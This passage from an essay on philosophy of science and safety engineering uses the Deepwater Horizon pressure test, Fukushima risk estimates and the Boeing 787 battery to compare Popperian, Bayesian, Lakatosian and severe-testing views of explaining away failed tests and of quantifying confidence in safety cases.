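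The bladder effect had testable consequences too. A rubber ring can bulge only so far, so it can push out only a limited amount of fluid. If the crew had left the drill pipe open, flow from a squeezed ring would soon have stopped, while flow from a leaking well would have continued. And if the ring had moved far enough to displace several barrels, the mud above it would have moved down by the same volume, lowering the level in the riser.

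The kill line provided an even simpler check, because it and the drill pipe opened into the same space below the ring. In testimony reproduced in *Appendix G* by BSEE, the American offshore regulator, a witness explained that both pipes contained seawater and that "either one would be seeing the same pressure". Pressure from a squeezed ring should therefore have appeared in both, but the crew found 1,400 psi in the drill pipe and none in the kill line. The bladder effect does not explain this difference.

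Someone could still have reconciled the bladder effect with the gauges by assuming that the kill line was blocked or contained a fluid heavy enough to balance the pressure. Investigators later considered both possibilities. But if either was true, the lack of flow from the kill line was no evidence that the cement was sound, so the crew could not consistently explain the gauges this way and also count the final test as a pass.

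Grünbaum's point applies here because the crew's replacement assumption, together with the claim that the cement was sound, didn't imply what they observed. Also assuming a blocked pipe would have repaired the explanation, but it would have undermined the only favourable result. The crew could have checked for a blockage by pumping a small amount of seawater down the kill line and watching the drill-pipe gauge for a response.

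This case also shows a gap in Popper's rule. The rule allows someone to propose the bladder effect because it was independently testable, but that doesn't justify relying on it before testing it. A physicist can pursue an untested explanation for years without much harm, but a drilling crew that acts on one may open the well. For safety decisions, the rule should also treat a failed test as a failure until the excuse for it has passed its own test.

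*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) supports this addition. It defends Popper's approach by arguing that researchers can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have withstood tests and use the result to decide what to blame. The principle that connected fluids settle to a common pressure had withstood centuries of tests. The crew could point to no successful test of the bladder effect, and *Deep Water* reports that every industry expert the Commission consulted dismissed it.

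### How Bayesians apportion blame

When evidence counts against the combination, a Bayesian can lower the probability of both the claim and the assumption, by different amounts, instead of rejecting just one. Jon Dorling showed this in 1979 with an example from nineteenth-century astronomy that Mayo works through. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that tidal friction hardly affects the Moon, gave the wrong value for a slow change in the Moon's motion. Dorling supposed that an astronomer was 90 per cent confident in the theory and 60 per cent confident in the assumption. He also supposed that the observed value was 50 times as probable if tidal friction mattered as it was if friction was negligible and Newton was wrong.

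The observation rules out the combination of Newton's theory and negligible friction. We can find the relative weight of each remaining combination by multiplying the two priors by the relative probability of the observation:

| Newton's theory | Tidal friction | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Matters | 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 | 18.00 |
| False | Negligible | 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.06 |
| False | Matters | 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 | 2.00 |

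The total is 20.06. Confidence in Newton's theory is now 18/20.06, or 0.897, almost unchanged from 0.90. Confidence that friction is negligible has fallen from 0.60 to 0.003. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended the Bayesian approach in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They considered examples like this one strong evidence that the approach is correct, and claimed that rival approaches could not even begin to solve Duhem's problem.

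We can analyse a pressure test in the same way, with invented numbers. Suppose the pressure rises with these probabilities:

- 0.01 if the barrier is sound and nothing distorts the reading
- 0.5 if the barrier is sound but a distortion, such as a bladder effect, is present
- 0.9 if the barrier is unsound

One crew trusts the test. It gives a sound barrier a probability of 0.90 and a distortion only 0.02. If the barrier is sound, the probability of a rise is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0198. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the barrier is sound after a rise is

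$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.0198}{0.90 \times 0.0198 + 0.10 \times 0.9} \approx 0.17$$

Another crew doubts the test and trusts the barrier. It starts with 0.99 for a sound barrier and 0.30 for a distortion.

| | Crew that trusts the test | Crew that doubts the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound barrier, before the test | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Distortion, before the test | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a rise if the barrier is sound | 0.0198 | 0.157 |
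| Sound barrier, after a rise | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Distortion, after a rise | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The crews saw the same gauge, agreed on how each condition would affect it and calculated correctly, yet one now thinks the barrier has probably failed and the other blames a distortion. Both priors contribute to the difference. If the trusting crew had started at 0.99 for the barrier but 0.02 for a distortion, it would have ended at 0.69 for the barrier. If it had started at 0.90 for the barrier and 0.30 for a distortion, it would have ended at 0.61.

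So under Bayes' rule, explaining away a bad result can be legitimate, depending on how plausible the explanation was beforehand. This is reasonable if people had grounds for their priors. The rule offers much less protection if a crew first thinks of the bladder effect after the pressure has risen and then decides that it was 30 per cent likely all along. Writing down the probability of a distortion before the test would serve the same purpose as Popper's advance agreement on background knowledge.

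A posterior of 0.95 is also less reassuring than it sounds. The doubting crew's probability that the barrier is unsound has risen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 18. If that crew required 99 per cent confidence before removing the mud, it would have to stop, even though it still thinks the barrier is probably sound. If it went ahead, it would be wrongly assuming that the well is safe enough to open because a distortion is the likeliest explanation.

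The real crew may have made a mistake that no prior would excuse. Rae and Alexander describe research by Keyser and Woods on "fixation errors", in which people form a sensible first view and fail to revise it when new information arrives. In one example, an operator ignores alarms because he "knows" that they do not match the state of the system. One of BP's well site leaders still believed in the bladder effect after the blowout. According to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, he told senior engineers less than a week later that it explained the test results. By Bayesian standards, the loss of the well should have changed his mind, whatever his prior.

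### Strevens's alternative and its critics

Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that Dorling's solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. He proposed to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination of claim and assumption. If the two are independent, the new probability of the claim is

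$$P(C \mid \text{not both } C \text{ and } A) = \frac{P(C)\,[1 - P(A)]}{1 - P(C)\,P(A)}$$

The formula always lowers confidence in both the claim and the assumption, unless one of them was certain, and it lowers confidence in the claim more when the assumption was well supported. It requires only two priors, not an estimate of how probable the reading was under each alternative. For the crew that trusts the test, *P*(*A*), the probability that there is no distortion, is 0.98, and the formula gives a probability of 0.15 that the barrier is sound. For the crew that doubts the test, it gives 0.97. The full calculation gives similar results, 0.17 and 0.95.

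Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem with an idealisation far stronger than it appeared. In the pressure test, his formula matches the full calculation only if a rise is as probable with a sound barrier and a distortion as it is with an unsound barrier. These probabilities were 0.5 and 0.9 in the example, which are similar enough. But if the bladder effect were real but so weak that it produced such a large rise only 5 per cent of the time, the full calculation would give the doubting crew a probability of 0.71 that the barrier is sound, while Strevens's formula would still give 0.97.

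Strevens replied the same year that Fitelson and Waterman's main objection mischaracterised his assumptions. His formula covers only the effect of refuting the combination, and he had not claimed that evidence can have no other effect on a hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the formula as an analysis of Duhem's problem, but the formula is still not a good guide for a drilling crew, who need to know the total effect of the reading. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two Bayesian methods and also favours Dorling's. In the rig's case, Dorling's method has the advantage of including the probability that a bladder effect could produce 1,400 psi, which is the number people most needed to examine.

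### Mayo's objection

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks both methods start in the wrong place. She describes Dorling's calculation as a homework problem in which the scientists' conclusion is given and the task is to find probabilities that would justify it. Swapping the probabilities assigned to Newton's theory and the tidal assumption can justify the opposite conclusion just as well. The calculation shows what a person with particular beliefs should conclude, but Duhem's problem was to find out which hypothesis is at fault.

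She argues that people who blame an auxiliary assumption must put that explanation to a severe test, and that how strongly they believe the main claim is irrelevant. She uses Duhem's own doctor analogy against him. A doctor cannot take the patient apart, but can test for a throat infection without first working out the probability of every other disease.

Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that starlight passing near the Sun bent by about as much as Einstein had predicted, twice the Newtonian value. Defenders of Newton suggested other causes. One was that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics calculated that this would have required a large fall in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would in any case have been far too small. The physicist Oliver Lodge had an unusually strong prior belief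 in the Newtonian picture because he thought its ether let him communicate with his dead son. Nobody treated the strength of his belief as evidence for his alternative explanation.

Einstein's supporters also had an awkward result to explain, because one set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton. They blamed a mirror distorted by the Sun's heat and cited notes made at the time about a change of focus. Analysis of the photographs confirmed that the change was large enough to spoil the measurement. Newton's defenders had a motive to challenge this explanation but could not find grounds to do so.

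Mayo recommends giving a suspected cause a very good chance to produce the effect. If the effect still does not appear, the suspected cause can be ruled out. To test the bladder effect this way, engineers could put heavy mud above a closed rubber ring in a well they know is sealed, release the pressure below the ring, and see whether it returned to 1,400 psi. Nobody could have arranged this test on the rig in an evening, but the crew could have left the drill pipe open and measured the flow.

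A Bayesian can use such tests too. Suppose the doubting crew, now 0.95 confident that the barrier is sound, leaves the drill pipe open and finds that the flow continues. If continued flow has a probability of 0.02 with a sound barrier and 0.9 with an unsound one, the crew's confidence falls to 0.28. One well-chosen test has outweighed the priors that kept confidence high after the first reading. Mayo can reply that the evidence against the barrier came from the test and the priors only delayed the conclusion. That is largely true here, but a crew with no time for another test still has to decide what to do, and the Bayesian calculation at least shows that it is taking a 1 in 18 risk that the barrier is unsound.

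Mayo also criticises Bayesians for taking the evidence as given. Howson and Urbach wrote that how a person came to accept a piece of evidence is irrelevant to their theory of support. It was highly relevant on the rig, because the lack of flow from the kill line was evidence about the cement only if the line was open to the well and free of heavy fluid. A careful Bayesian would include doubt about the line in the calculation, but applying Bayes' rule would not prompt her to think of it.

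By the end of the evening, the crew had blamed the rising pressure first on a leaking ring and then on the bladder effect. Popper's rule, Bayes' rule and Mayo's tests can each apply to either explanation separately, but none of them applies directly to a habit of finding a new explanation whenever the last one fails.

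## Lakatos: judging how a claim is revised over time

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed judging the whole series of revisions that people make to save a claim, rather than each one separately. He made this proposal in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

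Lakatos built on Popper but thought the simplest version of falsificationism misdescribed science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he objected that it made too many scientists look irrational for keeping hypotheses they should have recognised as refuted. In one of his examples, astronomers knew for 85 years, by his count, that Mercury strayed from its Newtonian path before they treated this as a refutation of Newton's theory. He argued that if good scientists often protect theories from contrary results, we should set standards for how they do it.

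### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos called a connected series of theories a research programme. Its hard core consists of the statements researchers have decided not to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. A protective belt surrounds the core and contains auxiliary assumptions, for example about how many planets there are or how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, researchers blame an assumption in the belt and change it.

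They don't have to wait for failures, either. Newton started with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them size, and finally let them pull on one another. He knew the early models were false, and he had a rough plan for improving them.

To judge such changes, Lakatos considered a series of theories in which each version deals with some anomaly and keeps whatever content of its predecessor no test has refuted. He defined the series as:

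- theoretically progressive if each new version predicts a novel fact, meaning one that was improbable or even impossible according to earlier knowledge
- empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions
- progressive if it is both, and degenerating if it is not.

Astronomers explained the odd path of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet and then found Neptune, so their revision passed both parts of the test. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. That revision predicted something new too, but nobody found Vulcan. Someone who had said only that "an unknown influence" was disturbing Mercury would have predicted nothing. Lakatos compared such explanations to the one given by the doctors in Molière's play, who say that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

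Logic alone can settle whether a revision predicts something new, but finding out whether the prediction is true "may take an indefinite time". Lakatos therefore required only occasional confirmation.

In safety work, the core is usually "this kind of system is safe enough". The belt includes the failure data, the largest flood the designers assumed, the design itself and the operating limits, and each incident leads to a change in at least one of these. Unlike astronomers, engineers can change the machine as well as the theory. A redesign can make a false claim true, so the novel prediction to look for is often about how the redesigned machine will behave.

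### Four defences of the reactor estimates

After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, regulators and nuclear experts defended a slightly different core claim, that calculations of how often reactors melt down are accurate enough to rely on. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013) sorts their arguments into four defences. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, accepts that no disproof is conclusive and that regulators should not abandon a method at the first bad sign, but he objects that they have found a reason to set aside every accident. He does not apply Lakatos's test, but we can apply it by asking what each defence predicted.

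The interpretive defence is that the calculations never failed. Engineers design a plant for a stated set of conditions, its design basis, and the tsunami exceeded it. The American Nuclear Society suggested that, given the scale of the disaster, Fukushima could be considered a "success". This defence predicts nothing new, and it removes content from the original claim, which no longer covers accidents caused by conditions that the designers failed to foresee. Downer replies that choosing the right conditions is part of assessing a plant, so an event beyond the design basis shows that the assessment was wrong. Defenders could have made the revision progressive by stating how often waves of each height would reach each coastal plant, because observations of smaller waves would soon have begun to test those figures.

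According to the relevance defence, Fukushima was unrepresentative because its reactors were old or Japanese regulators were lax. This implies a prediction that reactors elsewhere will do better, and similar predictions have a poor record. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, which exploded three years later. A defender could say that the narrow statement survived, since Chernobyl began with a surge of power and Three Mile Island with a loss of coolant, but people had taken the statement as an assurance of safety. Western officials then called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident", and the next meltdowns happened in Japan, in reactors of American design.

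Blaming the age of the design also implies that similar reactors elsewhere are less safe than newer ones, which can be tested. Downer counts 23 American plants with the same type of reactor, a type that regulators had repeatedly reassessed and approved. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) describes one plant of similar design, Vermont Yankee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had recently extended its licence by 20 years when its operator went to court in April 2011 to keep it open. Anyone who excuses the calculations because the reactors were old should have asked for that extension to be reviewed.

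According to the compliance defence, the calculations were sound but people broke the rules. The plant's operator had concealed breaches for years. This defence implies that plants where everyone follows the rules will not melt down. Nobody can test that if investigators identify the rule-breakers only after an accident, and Downer notes that nearly every accident inquiry finds some error or misconduct. An inspector could test a better version by ranking plants on their recorded violations and predicting which will have more near misses. Even if that prediction held, it would not justify the original figures, because staff at real plants sometimes break rules and a realistic estimate has to allow for that.

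### Lessons learned

Downer calls the last argument the redemption defence. Its supporters admit that the assessments contained errors and claim that experts have now found and corrected them. This is the nuclear industry's best answer because it can involve changes to the plants. After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and began revising them to better account for flooding. If an operator moves its generators above the highest expected wave, it is predicting that the plant will keep power through the next great flood. This prediction is novel because the old design implied the opposite.

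Downer doubts that the reviews led to many substantial corrections. The Commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt the changes that its own post-Fukushima work might require, and its chairman voted against the licences for that reason. Downer also objects that nobody can show that the revised assessments are free of errors. That is true, but the standard is too strict, because a claim that a reactor melts down less than once in a million years can be true even if the assessment contains many small errors. Lakatos would ask only whether the corrections led to successful new predictions.

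To support the industry's answer, the record would have to include events that the new design survived and the old one probably would not have, such as a flood that reached the generators' former position. Such events are rare. If a flood that size reaches a given plant once in 1,000 years, ten improved plants have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the improvements work.

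Lesser failures would provide evidence sooner than meltdowns would. Suppose the revised analysis implies that a backup generator fails when needed once every 50 years at each reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors should then have about ten such failures in five years. If the analysis were right, there would be only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of 25 or more, so 25 failures would show that it was wrong. Rose and Sweeting's lists of past incidents give the industry some support of this kind, though only one of the two lists shows a clear improvement.

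Aviation had far more opportunity to learn than nuclear power has had. Downer attributes the reliability of modern jetliners to lessons from billions of flights and thousands of accidents, and adds that the public tolerated a great deal of risk in the early decades. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) returns to this contrast. People are unlikely to tolerate a comparable number of reactor meltdowns while engineers improve their estimates.

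### The redesigned 787 battery

After two Boeing 787 batteries failed in January 2013, the Japan Transport Safety Board traced part of the problem to a test done during development. Engineers had driven a nail into a cell to create an internal short circuit. The heat did not run out of control, so the developers left the internal short-circuit test out of the safety assessment. But the battery box in that test lacked the ground wire that connects it to a real aircraft. The Board's diagnosis implied that a short circuit could destroy the battery with the wire in place, and tests with the wire confirmed this.

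Boeing changed the battery and its charger and put the battery inside a new enclosure. On 14 January 2014 a technician in the cockpit of a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita airport, near Tokyo, saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. One of the eight cells in the main battery had overheated and burst its safety disk. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes three purposes of the redesign, and each implies a prediction.

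| Purpose of the redesign | Prediction | What happened at Narita |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent overheating | Cells do not overheat | One cell overheated |
| Prevent heat from spreading | The other cells keep working | All seven kept their voltage, though the nearest showed some heat damage |
| Prevent fire if heat does spread | Nothing outside the enclosure burns | The area outside was clean, but heat had not spread through the battery |

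The prediction that the other cells would survive was novel in Lakatos's sense, because both failures in 2013 had damaged all eight cells with heat, and anyone judging by that record would have expected the same again. One success is only modest evidence that the changes worked. Suppose the other cells would survive 95 per cent of the time if the changes worked and 25 per cent of the time if they made no difference. The likelihood ratio is then 3.8, which raises an assessor's confidence that the changes worked from 50 to 79 per cent.

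The Bureau concluded that the measures against spreading and fire had both worked as intended. Its evidence is stronger for the measures against spreading, because a single hot cell did not test whether the enclosure could contain the failure of a whole battery. The aircraft was also on the ground with external power, so the Bureau's view that the battery could have supported continued flight, with 27 volts instead of the nominal 31, is a reasonable inference from measurements rather than an observation in flight.

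The attempt to prevent overheating failed. Investigators took several cells apart and considered metal particles, lithium deposits, wrinkled foil and cold weather, but could not find the cause of the short circuit. The Transport Safety Board counted three overheating events in less than 250,000 flight hours, two in the first 52,000 and one in roughly the next 200,000. If the new battery had vented at the originally estimated rate of once in ten million hours, the chance of even one venting in those 200,000 hours would have been about 2 per cent.

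So the revision was progressive for the claim that a failing cell will not endanger the aircraft, but the claim that cells hardly ever fail remained doubtful. Lakatos allows this kind of exchange, because a new version has to preserve only the unrefuted content of the old one. The Bureau still asked Boeing to keep looking for the cause and to improve the cells.

The comparison with reactors is somewhat unfair to the nuclear industry. The 787's enclosure was soon tested because the cells inside it were still unreliable. If the cells had stopped failing, the aircraft would have been safer, but no prediction about the enclosure would have been confirmed. A regulator should therefore count how many times a safety measure has been exposed to the danger it is meant to control, rather than how many years have passed without an accident. When such occasions are rare, engineers can create some, for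 example by cutting a plant's external power during a shutdown or overheating a cell in a laboratory.

### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos did not say when researchers must abandon a degenerating programme. He wrote only that its core "might have to be abandoned" once it stops anticipating new facts. Paul Feyerabend objected to this in "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in the same 1970 volume. He argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because a programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover. But if it is reasonable to wait until the limit, he added, it may be reasonable to wait a little longer.

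In a 1971 paper, Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to do. He held that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking. This is a good answer for a physicist who risks her own career. But a reactor operator also risks the lives of people who live nearby, and the regulator has to decide whether to allow that.

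Downer runs into the same difficulty. He insists that at some point the evidence against a claim becomes too strong to ignore, but he doesn't say where that point is. He asks whether people would have considered deterrence theory refuted or merely in need of refinement if the Cold War had ended in nuclear war.

Regulators can set a limit that would be arbitrary in science, because they can stop the use of a technology until its problems are fixed. For Lakatos, a theory is falsified only when a better one has superseded it, since giving up Newton's theory with nothing to replace it would have left astronomers unable to make predictions. But regulators could ground the 787 before Boeing had redesigned its battery, because passengers could fly in other aircraft. Closing a country's reactors is harder, because people need the electricity and other ways of generating it have their own dangers,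 but it is still possible.

A workable rule would withdraw permission to operate after a serious failure until the developers have written down what their revision predicts and the revision has passed at least one test that the old design would probably have failed. Laboratory tests would have to count, because otherwise no redesigned system could return to service. Boeing's new enclosure, for example, was already in service when the Narita battery failed. The rule doesn't answer Feyerabend, since a developer can always ask for one more attempt, but it does keep the system switched off during that attempt.

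### A Bayesian price for excuses

Bayesians can recover part of Lakatos's distinction without treating any statement as a protected core. Let *C* be the claim and *X* an excuse that someone adds to it after a failure. The probability of both together is

$$P(C \text{ and } X) = P(C)\,P(X \mid C)$$

which can never be higher than the probability of *C* alone. If the claim has a probability of 0.95 and the excuse, with no independent evidence for it, has 0.2, the combination starts at only 0.19.

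The excuse also affects confidence in the claim itself. Suppose that if a set of reactor calculations is reliable, a certain accident happens only when some unusual excuse is true, which has a probability of 0.2. If the calculations are unreliable, the accident has a probability of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is one third, so after the accident, an assessor who was 95 per cent confident in the calculations should lower her confidence to 86 per cent. If two more accidents each need a new excuse of the same quality, her confidence should fall to 68 and then to 41 per cent, which means she should think the calculations are probably unreliable even though no single excuse was absurd.

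Independent evidence for an excuse changes this. If inspectors can show that the accident had a cause that would have produced it whether or not the calculations were reliable, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she has little reason to lower her confidence. Downer makes the underlying Bayesian point in a note, writing that even if Fukushima's assessment was correct and Japan was merely unlucky, the accident should still reduce our confidence in the assessment.

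The Bayesian version also deals with the tacking paradox, a problem Lakatos admitted in his own version. By his definition, a series of theories becomes progressive if someone adds an unrelated prediction that turns out to be true. For example, an operator could respond to a flood by adding a surprising but correct forecast of its new turbines' electricity output to its safety case. Lakatos had to require that additions be connected to the theory by more than the word "and", which he conceded was a kind of simplicity requirement. For a Bayesian, the turbine forecast is equally probable whether or not the reactor is safe, so its success does not change confidence that the reactor is safe.

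Lakatos gave no stopping point, but an assessor can set one by choosing a threshold for acceptance. If she needs 90 per cent confidence in the calculations, she stops relying on them after the first accident, when her confidence is 86 per cent. A defender can try to postpone this by arguing that the excuse was much more probable than 0.2. When the excuse is rule-breaking, that argument undermines the original estimate, because if breaches serious enough to cause a meltdown are common, the calculations should have included them. If such breaches are rare, the accident is still strong evidence against the calculations.

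## Is the Bayesian standard too easy to meet?

An assessor can use the Bayesian standard to decide when to stop relying on a claim, for example when her confidence in it drops below 90 per cent. But Bayes' rule does not supply that threshold. Without one, the standard requires only that some evidence could lower the claim's probability, and almost every claim meets that requirement.

### How little the weak version excludes

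If any proposition can count as evidence, every claim with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 meets the Bayesian standard, because the claim's own negation would lower that probability to zero. Even "Someone will guess this password one day" meets it, although nobody could observe that its negation, "Nobody will ever guess it", is true. For the standard to exclude anything, "evidence" has to mean an observation that somebody could make.

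That restriction is still easy to satisfy. Suppose the designer of an interlock yawns during a review meeting. Tired engineers make more mistakes, so the yawn might be very slightly more probable if the interlock is faulty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99. An assessor who was 98 per cent confident in the interlock should now be 97.98 per cent confident. The yawn satisfies the letter of the standard, and an inventive critic could find something similar for nearly any claim. (Weak evidence can add up, but it would take 69 independent observations of this strength to halve the odds.)

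A very high prior causes the opposite problem, because even strong evidence may barely lower it. Someone who began with odds of a million to one in favour of the 787's certified rate would still have been 99.4 per cent confident in it after both battery failures. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since no evidence can then change it. This advice, which he called Cromwell's rule, doesn't prevent the problem, because it allows odds of a million to one.

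### The idle conjunct

A claim can also meet the standard even if no evidence bears on part of it. An example is "The interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on, and without it someone would eventually have been hurt." The first half is claim (a). The second half is that the interlock is necessary, which, by Herley's argument, no observation could refute. If the door opens during a test, the probability of the whole combination falls almost to zero, so the combination meets the standard even though the test gives no evidence about the second half.

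Strict falsifiability has the same defect, because an observation that contradicts one part of a conjunction contradicts the whole conjunction. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this objection in 1950 against using falsifiability as a criterion of meaning, a use that Popper rejected. Hempel's example was "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect", which a single black swan would falsify.

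Favourable evidence has a similar effect. Suppose an assessor gives the first half a probability of 0.9 and the second half 0.8, and treats them as independent. She then observes ten thousand clean pulls and assumes, as before, that a faulty interlock would fail on one pull in a thousand.

| | Interlock claim alone | Combined claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pulls | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Probability after the pulls | 0.999995 | 0.80 |
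| Log ratio of after to before | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Likelihood ratio | About 22,000 | About 1.6 |

By the log ratio, the pulls support the combined claim exactly as well as they support the interlock claim, so adding the second half appears to make no difference. The likelihood ratio is lower for the combined claim, because that claim can be false in a way that no number of pulls would expose. This is a reason to prefer the likelihood ratio when comparing claims that differ in content.

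The obvious remedy is to apply the standard to each part of a claim separately. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this with an example about playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at one half. They conclude that when a claim in a safety case is a conjunction, every element needs its own support. Followers of Popper can adopt the same rule.

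Rewording can defeat the Bayesian rule, however. Someone could replace the second half with "Either the interlock is faulty, or without it someone would eventually have been hurt." Together with the first half, this says the same as before. The reworded half has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.82, which falls to 0.80 after ten thousand clean pulls. The pulls lower its probability by eliminating a faulty interlock, one of the two ways it could be true, but they provide no information about accidents. The strict standard rejects the reworded half because no observation could contradict it. The likelihood ratio is 0.88, so a Bayesian can exclude it only by requiring a larger effect.

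### Calculated confidence in whole safety cases

Engineers face a practical version of this problem when they calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with probabilities for each dependence. Six used related theories that distinguish ignorance from disbelief, and one used a weighted average.

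Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three had no suitable published example.

One counterexample is a safety case with 21 hazards. The top claim is that the developers have eliminated every hazard or reduced it sufficiently. For 20 of the hazards, the evidence is a formal verification, a mathematical check of the design. Each verification starts with a score of 0.80 for how well it supports its claim.

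| Version of the safety case | Score for the top claim |
|---|---|
| All the evidence is favourable | 0.801 |
| One verification scores only 0.05 | 0.765 |
| The verifications are favourable but the operating history scores only 0.05 | 0.777 |
| One verification scores only 0.05, and the analysts list 19 other hazards as one | 0.079 |

A disastrous result for one hazard lowers the score by less than four points. Confidence falls, as the weak standard requires, but the method still rates the case as acceptable. The second and last rows describe the same system with the same evidence, but the method rejects the case in the last row because the analysts grouped the hazards differently.

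This failure comes from the method, not from Bayes' rule. If the scores were probabilities, the top claim in the second row could not score above 0.05, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. Graydon and Holloway likewise say their results do not show that the underlying theories are wrong.

Another counterexample involves claim (c), that the list of hazards is complete. In a belief network that Zhao and colleagues published, 85 per cent confidence in the list gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway found that raising confidence in the list to 99.9 per cent gave 90.0 per cent confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent still gave 86.4 per cent. These results lie on a straight line, so the network contains the assumption that a system is 86.4 per cent likely to be safe even if the list is certainly incomplete.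 Few engineers would accept that assumption if they saw it stated, but it is hard to see inside a network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument logically sound. Assessors could not accept a verification that scores 0.05 as true, so they would stop and correct the case first. For the incomplete list, their method multiplies confidence in the hazard-by-hazard argument (90 per cent) by confidence in the list. This gives 76.5 per cent for the original example and 0.09 per cent for the pessimistic one.

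Bloomfield and Rushby deal with both counterexamples in their reply, but they concede a good deal. They say most methods, including their new one, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They no longer recommend their older method for general use. It multiplied confidence in all the parts, so 100 independent claims at 99 per cent each gave only 37 per cent for the whole. In their approach, a yes-or-no judgement of soundness protects the case against contrary evidence, and the confidence figure is an additional check.

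Practitioners seem to work in a similar way. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed people who had worked on real safety cases and found that they relied mainly on peer review, checklists and searches for defeaters. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the interviewees doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" or that the calculations were trustworthy.

Unaided judgement isn't very consistent either. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students graded steps of arguments on a five-point scale and later regraded some of the steps. Their second grades typically differed from their first by between 0.6 of a point and a full point. In a separate survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one of the twelve methods would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. All 21 had only watched a presentation about the method, so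 the survey measured their expectations and not the method's accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway also point out that few of the papers explain how to use the calculated figure. A result of 80 per cent could be far too low to justify deploying a system, just enough, or more than enough. Without a rule for deciding from the figure, nobody can say which evidence would have changed the decision.

### Severe tests

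Mayo, who objected to the Bayesian treatment of auxiliary assumptions, would ask whether a claim has passed a severe test, rather than whether evidence could lower its probability. A severe test is one that would very probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Checking whether an interlock's designer yawned is not a severe test of the interlock's safety, because the designer of a faulty interlock would probably not have yawned either.

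A Bayesian can reply that requiring a severe test means requiring a likelihood ratio far from 1. If safe systems pass a test 98 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 70 per cent, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 in favour of safety. If unsafe systems pass 2 per cent of the time and the rate for safe ones is unchanged, the ratio is 49.

The reply needs to specify that the ratio is for a pass. Suppose an inspector searches the files for a letter in which the designer admits to faking the drawings. Such a letter might be 1,000 times as probable if the interlock is faulty. But if only one faulty interlock in 1,000 comes with a letter, finding no letter is only 1.001 times as probable if the interlock works as it is if the interlock is faulty. The search is a very poor test, even though it could produce strong evidence of a fault, because a faulty interlock would almost always pass.

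Mayo rejects the equation even with this correction. One reason she gives in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) is that a likelihood ratio depends only on the result obtained, while severity depends on what the whole procedure would have done with other results. For example, an analyst might compare 20 subsystems before and after a redesign, looking for an improvement that would occur by chance in each 5 per cent of the time. She finds one in a pump and reports that the redesign improved the pump. The likelihood ratio for this claim is the same as if she had tested only the pump. But if the redesign did nothing, and the subsystems are independent, the search had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one such improvement.

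Bayesians can answer that the analyst should report all 20 comparisons and that a claim picked out by the data usually deserves a low prior. Mayo objects that the fault lies in the search, which would have been bad at catching errors even if the claim about the pump had been quite plausible beforehand. If the analyst named the pump before looking at the data, both sides would be satisfied and their disagreement would make little practical difference.

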